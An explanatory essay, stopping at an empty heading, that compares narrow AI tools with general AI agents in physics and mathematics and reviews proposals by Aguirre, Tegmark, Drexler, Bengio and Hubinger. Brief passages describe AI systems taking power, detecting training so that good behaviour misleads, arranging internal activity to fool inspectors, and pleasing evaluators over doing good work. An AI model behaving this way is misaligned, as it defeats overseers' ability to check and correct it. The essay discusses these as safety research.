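# Narrow AI tools and general AI agents in physics and mathematics research

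## What makes a research AI narrow or general, a tool or an agent

Physicists and mathematicians now do part of their research with artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the systems they use can do only one job, such as working out missing numbers in a particular formula of particle physics. Others are general-purpose models, which researchers can use for almost any task they can put into words, including drafting emails and writing software. Since 2025, general-purpose models have done much of the same work as the specialised systems and have solved problems that had been open for decades. Should the two fields rely on specialised systems or on general agents?

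"Narrow" and "general" describe how many fields a system covers, while "tool" and "agent" describe how much it does without being asked. People who argue about research AI often treat these two properties as one.

### Breadth and autonomy

A narrow, or specialised, system can do useful work in only one field or on one type of problem. Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on its autonomy, which is separate from its breadth. A tool returns an answer when asked and leaves every further action to a person, while an agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, searching, running code and revising its plan as it goes.

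Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on separate properties, including autonomy and generality. They give AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality, because it plays a whole game without help but can play no other game. ChatGPT-3.5, a chat model from 2022, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. These grades are the pair's own judgements and both systems are old, but it is hard to dispute that AlphaGo is the more autonomous of the two despite being narrower.

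*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to an earlier taxonomy with only two categories, "narrow" and "general". A graded scale suits research systems better. A program that proves theorems in algebra and number theory is much broader than one that completes a single formula, but both are narrow compared with a chat model.

Breadth comes mostly from training. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building autonomous AI that outperforms people at everything, Aguirre (2025) defines narrow AI partly by its need for retraining on each new task. Autonomy is more of a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes one example agent, keeps its model, tools and working environment fixed, and varies its autonomy over five levels by changing the user's role.

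Real systems exist in all four combinations. *Transforming the Bootstrap* (Cai, Merz and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrow tool, a neural network that only predicts whole-number coefficients in a scattering amplitude, the formula that gives the probability of each outcome when particles collide. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which is narrow but autonomous. It can search for days without human help, but only for proofs in a formal language.

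A chat model that answers one question is general but not much of an agent. OpenAI disproved a famous geometry conjecture in May 2026 "via a straightforward query to a chatbot", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, and Stuff (2026) reports that the model was general-purpose. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its day, is both general and an agent when it runs inside a coding harness such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which lets it read files, run programs, look at the errors and try again.

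A chat model can become an agent without retraining, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its tools and surroundings. Narrow systems can gain autonomy too. In *Learning Scattering Amplitudes with Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, Velie, Jha and colleagues (2026) added a search procedure to an amplitude model. The model now does more of the solving by itself but still works only on amplitudes.

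Breadth also affects predictability. Aguirre points out that a strong chess program makes moves nobody could foresee, but it will not do anything except play chess. The range of things a general-purpose model might do is itself uncertain, because it has some abilities that its developers neither planned nor predicted.

### How the systems work

A neural network is a long calculation governed by a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers give it examples, score its output and adjust the weights slightly to improve the score, repeating this a huge number of times. They don't write the rules for the task and can't simply read them off the weights after training.

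A transformer is a neural-network design for sequences of symbols. It calculates how much weight each symbol should have in the meaning of the others, and uses these weights to make its prediction. The symbols are often pieces of words, but physicists can also train a transformer from scratch on a small symbolic language in which each "word" labels one term of a formula.

A large language model (LLM) is a transformer trained on an enormous amount of text to predict text. Today's general-purpose models are built on LLMs. To predict text about chemistry, contract law and knot theory, an LLM has to acquire abilities in all of them. Some people call LLMs narrow because predicting words is a single task, but Aguirre thinks this is misleading, and the record of the past two years supports him.

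Reinforcement learning replaces worked examples with trial and error. The system tries something and gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires only a reliable way of scoring, which a verifier can provide. A verifier is a program that checks a proposed answer without having to find it. For example, finding the prime factors of a 300-digit number can be beyond any computer, but checking proposed factors by multiplying them together takes almost no time.

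Some checks can rule out a wrong answer but cannot confirm the right one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that he could reject a claim that 131 times 137 is four million without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. This test rules out half of all wrong answers.

Proofs can be given a much stronger check with a proof assistant. This is software in which mathematicians write a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects every step. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, checked an argument from one of his own papers in Lean, he found a gap in a step that had seemed clear.

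A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, which makes it an agent. Aguirre calls the parts of a harness "tooling" and "scaffolding". *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, identifies compounding errors over long tasks as the main way generalist agents fail. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and no errors are caught, a 100-step job has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing without an error. A verifier that catches a bad step and sends the agent back to redo it stops errors from accumulating, which is one reason agents do well in mathematics.

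### From computer algebra to general models

In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported on the Logic Theory Machine, a program that searched for proofs and found several for propositions in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Yang-Hui He, in *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics*, calls it arguably the first AI system.

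Physicists needed machines because their calculations involved so much algebra. They work out what particles do by adding up Feynman diagrams, pictures that each stand for one term of the calculation, and more precise calculations need more diagrams. The first correction to the electron's magnetism requires one diagram, the second 7, the third 72 and the fourth 891. In 1963 the Dutch physicist Martinus Veltman wrote a program called Schoonschip for such calculations, as Jos Vermaseren recalls in CERN Courier's *The most important tool you've never heard of* (2026). Tony Hearn started another, REDUCE, at about the same time.

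According to *FORM for Pedestrians* (Heck, 2000), REDUCE gradually became a general-purpose system and an ancestor of Maple and Mathematica, the algebra packages that scientists of all kinds now use. Schoonschip remained a fast, specialized program for particle physics, and Vermaseren designed its successor, FORM, in the same spirit. Heck judged the general packages too slow and memory-intensive for very large computations. He was writing a FORM tutorial, so some partiality is likely, but the physicist Thomas Gehrmann gave CERN Courier a similar account. He said that physicists usually did the most advanced calculations in FORM and repeated many of them in Mathematica or Maple a few years later, once computers had more memory.

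Specialisation gave a lead of a few years, but it also left a whole field dependent on a program that one theorist maintained for decades. Joshua Davies, who works on the current version, says the program's future isn't secure. The parallel with AI is limited, since all these programs follow rules that people wrote and none of them learns.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They listed small patterns of countries, called configurations, at least one of which must appear in every map. The computer then showed that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them, so no counterexample exists. Quanta Magazine (2026) says that they reduced the list to 1,936 configurations and then to 1,482; Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, gives 1,834. Either way,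 the list was far too long to work through by hand. A version in Coq followed in 2005, and by Cook's account everyone now accepts the theorem, though nobody has a proof that lets a reader see why it is true. The proof doesn't meet Buzzard's standard for understanding a result, which is that it should "fit in your brain".

Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, were using AI to look for new particles in the 1990s, but Yang-Hui He dates its arrival in theoretical physics and pure mathematics to 2017 and 2018. He suspects that theorists held back because they want explanations, which a black box does not give. The amplitude transformer belongs to this period of neural networks that researchers trained for a single problem.

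General models followed quickly. In 2025 Google DeepMind released AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its general model Gemini. Burtsev and colleagues report that when experts tried it on 67 mathematical challenges, it mostly rediscovered the best known solutions and improved on several. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's geometry result came in May, and Scientific American also credits the company's GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, which is more than 50 years old.

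### Checking a proof and testing a theory

Mathematics and theoretical physics are a good test case for choosing between narrow systems and general agents because trials take little time and few resources. An AI system in a biology laboratory has to wait for cells to grow, whereas experiments in theoretical research are "cheap, fast and digital", as Burtsev and colleagues put it, and the data are clean. The mathematician Vladimir Arnold made the same point in a joke that Yang-Hui He quotes: "mathematics is the part of physics where experiments are cheap".

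Carl Friedrich Gauss ran such an experiment at sixteen. He counted primes in tables, extended the tables by hand, and conjectured that the number of primes up to x, written π(x), grows like x/ln(x), meaning that the ratio of the two tends to 1. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 72,382. The ratio is 1.08, and it approaches 1 slowly as x grows. But no table could prove the conjecture, because it concerns infinitely many numbers. Jacques Hadamard and Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin finally proved it in 1896.

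Checking a proof written in a formal language is a finite procedure that ends in a yes or no. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), including Tao, stresses that a yes establishes that one formal statement follows from the declared axioms. People must still judge whether that statement says what the mathematician meant, since a system can correctly prove the wrong theorem, and whether the result is new or worth having.

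A physical theory must also agree with observation, which checking the algebra cannot establish. Around 1969, a new measurement of a basic constant contributed to a severe disagreement between theory and experiment over the Lamb shift, a small gap between two energy levels of hydrogen. The error could have been in the theory, the measurements or the algebra, and physicists had to go back to a 1966 calculation that nobody had independently verified. A perfect algebra checker would have ruled out errors in the algebra, but not in the theory or the measurements.

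Physicists also rely on much that nobody has proved. Yang-Hui He notes that their calculations with Feynman diagrams match experiment very accurately, although the underlying framework, quantum field theory, still has no rigorous mathematical formulation. An AI's success with proofs is therefore weaker evidence of its ability in physics than it may seem. The amplitude work is closer to mathematics in this respect, because exact relations within the theory it studies, planar N = 4 super Yang–Mills, let researchers check coefficients that a collider cannot test. That theory is closely related to the one that describes Higgs boson production at the Large Hadron Collider.

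### Where the views part

Burtsev and colleagues expect progress to come from "ecosystems of specialized agents" and doubt that it will come from a single all-purpose AI mathematician. General models produced several of the best-known results of 2026, which challenges this view. Specialised systems may still do things that general ones cannot, as FORM did for decades, or their lead may have shrunk to months. To find out, researchers would need to compare both kinds on the same problems.

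Views also differ on what work should be left to researchers. The same authors argue that AI systems lack the taste to choose questions worth asking, and that people still make the decisive creative leaps. An agent that plans its own work takes over steps that a tool would leave to a person, and researchers may learn their subject by doing some of those steps.

A narrow system may not stay narrow. A general agent can call a specialised prover as one of its tools, and developers can extend a specialised system in ways its first builders did not plan.

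The last disagreement is over harm. Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he wants science to use AI that doesn't combine all three. He doesn't claim that such AI is harmless. The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, compares a tool to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. The danger of an AI tool for physics or mathematics would depend on what other people can do with its results, and on whether a general agent would have given them the same results anyway.

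## The case for powerful tools confined to one field

Two physicists, Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have argued at length that science should rely on powerful AI tools. Tegmark makes his case in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Both are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. They want science to use much more AI than it does now, but they also want governments to stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tegmark defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person.

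Their case has three premises: narrow tools are enough for scientific discovery, narrow systems behave predictably, and institutions can stop developers from going beyond such tools. A reader could accept the first two and still reject the third.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and treats each word as a separate property. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks. People have all three properties, and a machine that also had them, at the level of top experts, could replace the people supervising it. Aguirre expects such a machine to take power if it can, because power is useful for almost any goal.

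Aguirre thinks a system is manageable if it lacks autonomy, generality or high capability. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous but too limited to do great damage. A very capable general model may be unable to do anything except answer. Aguirre would hold the developers of such systems to ordinary liability, under which a victim has to show fault. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault.

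AlphaGo is his example of a system that is "capable but narrow and very controllable". It plays Go better than any person. DeepMind trained it to win at Go, and it has no other goal when it plays. Like a chess program, it is unpredictable only in its moves.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded AlphaGo fairly high for autonomy, but Aguirre's test is stricter. He looks for systems that can carry out long tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world, with little human oversight. Playing Go hardly qualifies, and AlphaProof's search for formal proofs probably doesn't either.

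The line between narrow and general systems is less clear than the AlphaGo example suggests. Aguirre classes MuZero, a later DeepMind program, as strongly general, alongside GPT-4. MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without access to the rules, but DeepMind trained it separately for each game. If a narrow system is one that needs retraining for each new task, MuZero looks narrow.

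Aguirre would tie regulation to the number of properties in which a system is strong. The table below gives his proposed rules. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
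| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and a permanent off-switch |
| Any system above a set limit on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, belongs in the second row, since Aguirre rates it strong in intelligence only. A frontier model that proves theorems inside a coding harness probably belongs in the fourth. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if users can easily make it so, as they can with a harness. Under his rules, a company would need official approval before training the kind of general agent that has begun to solve open problems.

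Aguirre concedes in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, that the three properties are hard to keep apart. Progress in one tends to raise the others, and an extremely capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent. He suggests training such models to be poor planners, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. This makes narrowness look like a better safeguard than passivity, because anyone can put a chat model in a harness and make it an agent, while a protein predictor would still only predict proteins.

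He also makes an exception for dangerous subjects. He writes that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. His three properties measure the risk that people lose control of a system, and a system that designs viruses could be dangerous even if people controlled it perfectly.

### AlphaFold and the promised benefits

Tegmark claims that tool AI can deliver almost everything people hope to get from AI, including new medicines, fewer road deaths, cleaner energy and customised education. In October 2024 he wrote that tool AI "just won the Nobel Prize" for its potential to revolutionise medicine. He was evidently referring to AlphaFold, which had just earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind a share of the chemistry prize.

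A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the positions of the atoms from the amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. A biologist decides which protein to study, whether to trust the prediction and what to do with it.

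According to Keep The Future Human, training AlphaFold also took only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. A limit on computation strict enough to prevent AGI could therefore still allow systems like AlphaFold.

Aguirre applies the same reasoning to physics. He writes on Keep The Future Human that to do better nuclear physics, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist ..." He believes developers could find a way to score nearly any well-defined task a person can do, then train a narrow system to do it better.

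Only some of the work of discovery suits narrow tools. Protein folding was unusually suitable because the question was fixed and experimenters had already worked out well over 100,000 structures that DeepMind could use for training. Filling in the coefficients of a scattering amplitude is a similar task. Aguirre would leave other work to people, such as choosing a theory to study or noticing that a method from one field might solve a problem in another. He is therefore claiming that a physicist with narrow tools is enough for discovery.

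Tegmark accepts that progress would be slower, and calls the later arrival of cures "a real cost". But he argues that almost everyone would still get the benefits if the world waited until it could build AGI safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. The argument gets weaker the longer the wait, because people who die in the meantime get nothing. He thinks even a couple of decades would be worth it.

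Neither of them insists that tools be purely narrow. Aguirre admits on Keep The Future Human that narrow systems can fail in unusual cases. A self-driving car, for example, needs a lot of general knowledge to drive reliably, even though driving looks like a narrow task. He suggests that developers with a fixed computing budget might spend half of it on general training and half on a few specialities. The resulting system would be superhuman in those specialities and near human level elsewhere, which would make it considerably more general than AlphaFold.

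Tegmark also wrote that AGI would add little "at the present time" to what tools could deliver. He wrote this before general-purpose models began to solve open problems in mathematics. These models aren't AGI by his definition, but they may not be tools either. If they count as tools, the record supports his claim but no longer supports narrow systems in particular. Otherwise, general systems have already brought benefits that his tools had not.

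### What makes a system a tool

The distinction between tool AI and agent AI became prominent through *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a review of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which looks for charities worth supporting. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the distinction between tools and agents.

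*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with what it would probably lead to and which other actions would also score well. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but leaves the driving to him.

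*Tools versus agents* gives the example of a system that is asked how to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases. An agent could carry out the first plan, whereas a tool, by Karnofsky's definition, would only describe the plans, and a person could reject the first.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post. According to its opening note, he thought the point about tools was mistaken but admitted the institute had not answered it clearly in writing. Critics have since argued that tools tend to become agents, as the title of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests.

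Karnofsky defined tools by whether a system acts, but Tegmark defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". Tegmark's examples include self-driving cars, which are agents by Karnofsky's definition. Neither definition requires a system to be narrow.

Tegmark and Aguirre both hold that a claim of control must include a number. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions. Where a system acts by itself, he wants a guarantee, meaning a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. Tegmark takes his standard from engineering. He puts the failure rate that regulators accept for a jet engine at below one in a million (0.0001 per cent) per hour, and the accepted risk of a reactor meltdown at below one in a million per year.

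Showing by testing alone that a system fails at most once in a million trials would take about three million independent trials without a failure. If a system passes n such trials, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at the 95 per cent level solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes p about 3/n. The trials must also resemble real use. Developers can arrange that for a program that takes only amino-acid sequences as input, but it is much harder for a general model because nobody can list the requests it will get.

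A narrow system's design can also rule out most of the failures that a guarantee of control is meant to cover. AlphaFold produces only atomic positions and reliability estimates, so it can return a wrong structure but can't send an email or delete a file.

Aguirre hopes that proof can eventually replace some testing. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, for example that a person can shut them down. In Keep The Future Human, he suggests that AI provers could extend this to much larger programs, including the software around a model and perhaps the model itself. He calls the plan very ambitious. If it worked, the theorem-proving systems that mathematicians want would also help people control more general AI systems.

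Readers of *The Hopium Wars* objected that Tegmark assumed what he had to prove by defining tools as controllable. Under that definition, they argued, "build tools" just means "build AI safely", which nobody disputes. He answered that his definition puts the burden of proof on companies. A company that could not show with numbers that its system was controllable would not be allowed to release it, as with aircraft and medicines. He added that some controllable things are still dangerous, such as plastic explosives, and that the law limits who may use those. Another reader warned that a single question might be enough to get a harmless assistant to write catastrophic code. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

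This is a good answer for regulation because the definition sets a test that a system can fail. But it makes Tegmark's promise that tools will bring nearly all the benefits of AI harder to support, since nobody can know whether that's true without knowing which systems would pass. AlphaFold probably would, but Tegmark gave no method for calculating the figure for a language model. If no language model passed, narrow systems would have to supply most of the benefits.

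### Science as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described how limited systems might cover the whole of science. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he pictured advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services". Each service completes a bounded task, such as translating a document or proposing a design for a molecule, with bounded resources and in a bounded time.

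Drexler notes that research consists of many tasks, such as finding relevant papers, proposing explanations, designing experiments and analysing data. Developers can automate these one at a time, each as a separate AI service. The output of one service becomes the input of another, some services check the work of others, and people set the goals and choose between proposals. When no service can do a new task, existing services help to build one that can, because AI development is also research and breaks down into tasks. The collection can therefore grow to cover any field and improve quickly without any part of it being an agent with long-term goals.

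In amplitude research, for example, physicists could divide a project among tools that each handle only one part of it. One service could search the literature, a transformer could propose the missing coefficients, and an algebra program could test them against exact relations. If the coefficients failed, a physicist could use another service to train a better transformer.

Drexler limits the task an AI service performs, but not the breadth of its knowledge. Translating well requires some knowledge of almost everything people write about, so a translation service may contain a very broad model. Yoshua Bengio has similarly proposed a scientific AI with broad knowledge and no goals. Language models have made Drexler's account more plausible, but it is not an argument for systems with knowledge of only one field.

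Keep The Future Human cites his model as an example of modular design. Aguirre adds that the components should communicate in ways people can follow, even when a less intelligible code would be more efficient. This matters because, by his own description, the combined system could be highly general and capable even though none of its parts came close to AGI. If the software connecting the services also decided what to do next, the combined system would also be autonomous. To avoid this, people or very simple software would have to connect the services.

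In 2026, Burtsev and colleagues restated part of this view by predicting ecosystems of specialised agents. But Drexler and Aguirre also wanted to keep people in control, which is less assured with a group of agents than with a group of tools.

### Whether institutions can hold the line

Aguirre doesn't expect companies to give up AGI without pressure. He proposes capping the total computation that goes into a system at 10²⁷ calculations, and the speed at which it runs at 10²⁰ calculations per second. He thinks governments could enforce both caps, because only a few companies make the specialised chips and the chips could contain locks and meters. The caps would leave plenty of room for narrow scientific tools. By his figures, training AlphaFold took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ calculations, about five million times less than the cap on total computation.

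The cap would become less effective as methods improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁹ calculations today would need about 10²⁷ in five years (2.5⁵ is about 98) and would fit under the cap. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and he accepts that it might not stay useful for long.

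Tegmark relies more on national self-interest. He expects the United States and China each to adopt safety standards in its own interest, because no government wants to lose control of its country to a machine. The two countries could then harmonise their standards, as regulators did for medicines and aircraft. In a November 2024 post that the Future of Life Institute reprinted in its newsletter, he wrote that AGI is so uncontrollable that China would not want it either.

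But a government could apply strict standards to commercial products while secretly building AGI for its army. It might knowingly accept some risk of losing control if it feared a rival more. Tegmark's argument works only if leaders believe that AGI would probably be uncontrollable, and many of the people building it don't. Medicines are an imperfect precedent, since a country that approves a dangerous drug mostly harms its own patients and gains no advantage over its rivals.

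Research groups face a smaller version of this problem. A physics department could restrict itself to narrow tools without waiting for a treaty. But if narrow tools weren't enough, a department with a general agent would publish first.

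## The case for a scientific AI with broad knowledge and no goals

A research group that finds narrow tools too limited may not have to adopt a general agent. Some AI researchers think broad knowledge is harmless if a system is limited in another way. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants a system without goals. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, has described one system that would learn a great deal of science but very little about people, and another that would never act or advise anyone, because researchers would only study what it had learned.

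Bengio's proposal builds on the idea of an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Researchers have mostly studied how to confine a superintelligent oracle that already exists, whereas Bengio wants to train one that never develops preferences.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people can lose control of an AI system only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. Their list does not include generality, one of Aguirre's three dangerous properties. Their "Scientist AI" could learn about everything, but it would have no goals and could only report probabilities. They think removing the goals should be enough, but they also restrict its actions because agency comes in degrees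 and they want a second safeguard.

Bengio and colleagues use "goal" to mean a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has a goal because it favours winning. A language model trained only to predict text doesn't have one, but companies usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly, which gives it a goal. Users can also write a goal into the prompt, and the model will then produce what a person with that goal might write. In the long term, Bengio and colleagues want to train a different kind of system from scratch.

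One part of it, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight. The weight depends on how well the theory predicts the data and how simple it is, and each extra bit needed to write the theory down halves its starting weight. The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

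The sum runs over all the theories. Suppose a detector records an unexpected signal, and the only possible explanations are a new particle and a fault in the detector. The numbers in this example are invented. The particle theory takes two more bits to write down, so it starts with a quarter of the fault theory's weight.

| | New particle | Detector fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the data | 0.2 | 0.8 |
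| Probability of the data under the theory | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Weight after the data | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability that a second detector sees the signal | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 0.12 and 0.08, which become 0.6 and 0.4 once rescaled to add up to 1. The probability that a second detector will see the signal is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.56.

A network that relied only on the more likely theory would answer 0.9. According to Bengio and colleagues, ordinary training does not penalize a network for putting all its weight on one of several theories that fit the data equally well. This can be dangerous when the question is whether an action will do harm and only one of the theories predicts that it will.

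Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average, and it might miss the best theory. Bengio and colleagues would give it all existing scientific theories to start with, but that doesn't help with theories nobody has thought of. They admitted in 2025 that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

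Physics looks like a favourable case. The consequences of its laws take a great deal of computation to work out, but the laws themselves are short, so a few well-chosen experiments might be enough to identify them. The world model could then generate as many practice examples as were needed to train the inference machine, much as AlphaGo learned from games it generated from a page of rules.

Most of the available data, however, is text by people who may be mistaken or lying. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes labelling this text before training. If a physicist writes that a particle exists, the training data would record only that the physicist wrote this, and the system would have to assign a separate probability to the particle's existence. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements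 count as facts, so a proof checked by Lean would presumably qualify, but an unchecked preprint would not. The labelling is meant to make the system explain what people write instead of imitating it, so that it doesn't pick up their goals. The paper sets out requirements for the labelling but no finished algorithm.

### What LawZero has built

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to develop the Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives its initial funding as $40 million and TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* gives it as $30 million, perhaps because one figure is in Canadian dollars and the other in US dollars. Canada has since committed C$150 million to the project and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's Polish-language report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych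 AI*. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components.

LawZero's published work is still mostly theory, and its research page lists no test of a trained Scientist AI. It does list an experiment on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out some values or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often identified the sentence with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use the same kind of blanking during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. If it can, its good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. The experiment supports LawZero's worries about current models, but it doesn't show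 that a Scientist AI would work.

The case for the alternative rests on the 2026 paper, which proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If untrained networks are grouped by similar scores on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

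Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because the disasters they consider would require the predictor to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way. In their example, a predictor that screens a chatbot's replies has to make 100 wrong judgements for each of 100 users before serious harm follows. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the figure means little, since a network that misjudges one kind of harm may get all 10,000 cases wrong for the same reason. They reply that such a widespread error would tend to worsen the training score.

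They argue that C should be small because training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a network for what happens after people use its answers. LawZero calls this "consequence invariance". But they concede that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it's small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the danger as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", which nobody has yet tested on a real system.

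### Leaving out knowledge of people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a powerful system that developers would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modelling anything outside those subjects. The system might become superhuman at proving theorems or designing proteins but still know too little about people to deceive them.

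He took the reasons for this from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. They use "human model" to mean any part of an AI system that represents what people want, approve of or do. They imagine a system that designs public transport for a new city. Planners test it on made-up cities, and the designs look good to them. The planners' approval is independent evidence that the designs are good if the system has no human model, but a system with one may have found designs that appeal to planners, which aren't always good designs.

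Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system that predicts people may be more likely to contain a part that behaves like an agent, because people are agents, though they think this adds only a little risk. Another of their concerns is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer.

Mathematics suits STEM AI best because a system can learn it without people approving its answers. Training with the Lean proof checker rewards proofs for being correct, not for impressing people. Theoretical physics has similar checks wherever exact relations exist. The amplitude transformer is already a very small STEM AI in the sense that the symbolic language it trains on contains nothing about people. An AI that plans transport could not be trained this way, because a good transport system depends on what passengers want.

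Even in mathematics, it is hard to exclude all information about people from the training data. Papers contain names, motives and arguments meant to persuade, and a library of formal proofs shows which theorems people found interesting. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that some of this information will leak in. Removing ordinary text also removes most of the material general-purpose models learn from, so those models' success on open problems in 2026 is weak evidence of how good a STEM AI would be.

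Hubinger also noticed that a system considering only technical problems could still design another AI that considers everything else, so its developers would have to check what kind of optimisation it performs as well as what it considers.

Scientist AI, unlike a STEM AI, is meant to understand people. Its designers want it to screen the actions of other AI systems, so it must be able to predict manipulation, which a STEM AI couldn't recognise. Bengio has compared Scientist AI to a psychologist, TRT World reports. He and his colleagues argue that a system can contain an accurate model of a malicious agent without being one itself. They also rule out training Scientist AI to please anyone, which removes much of the reason to distrust the planners' approval.

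### Reading a network instead of asking it

Hubinger's overview also describes "microscope AI", an idea he credits to Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers train a network to predict a dataset and check that it isn't pursuing an aim of its own. Then they examine its insides to find out which patterns it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without ever letting the network act.

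Mathematicians have done something like this on a small scale in a knot theory study, where they examined a trained network for clues to a theorem. The method suits people who want to understand a result, because they have to make sense of whatever they take from the network.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the numbers inside a large neural network aren't interpretable by default, even when its predictions are excellent. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this problem by writing its theories in words or formal language, so that a physicist could ask for the reasons behind any step. Bengio and colleagues still expect its quick answers to remain partly opaque, just as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to explain the judgement.

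Hubinger adds that a network with hidden aims might be dangerous even if people only inspected it. If it had learned that inspectors would look inside, it could arrange its internal activity to mislead them. The inspectors would have to rule this out with the same imperfect tools they use to inspect the network. Training the network only on mathematics should make such deception harder, because it would have little information about inspectors.

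### Answers that affect the outcome

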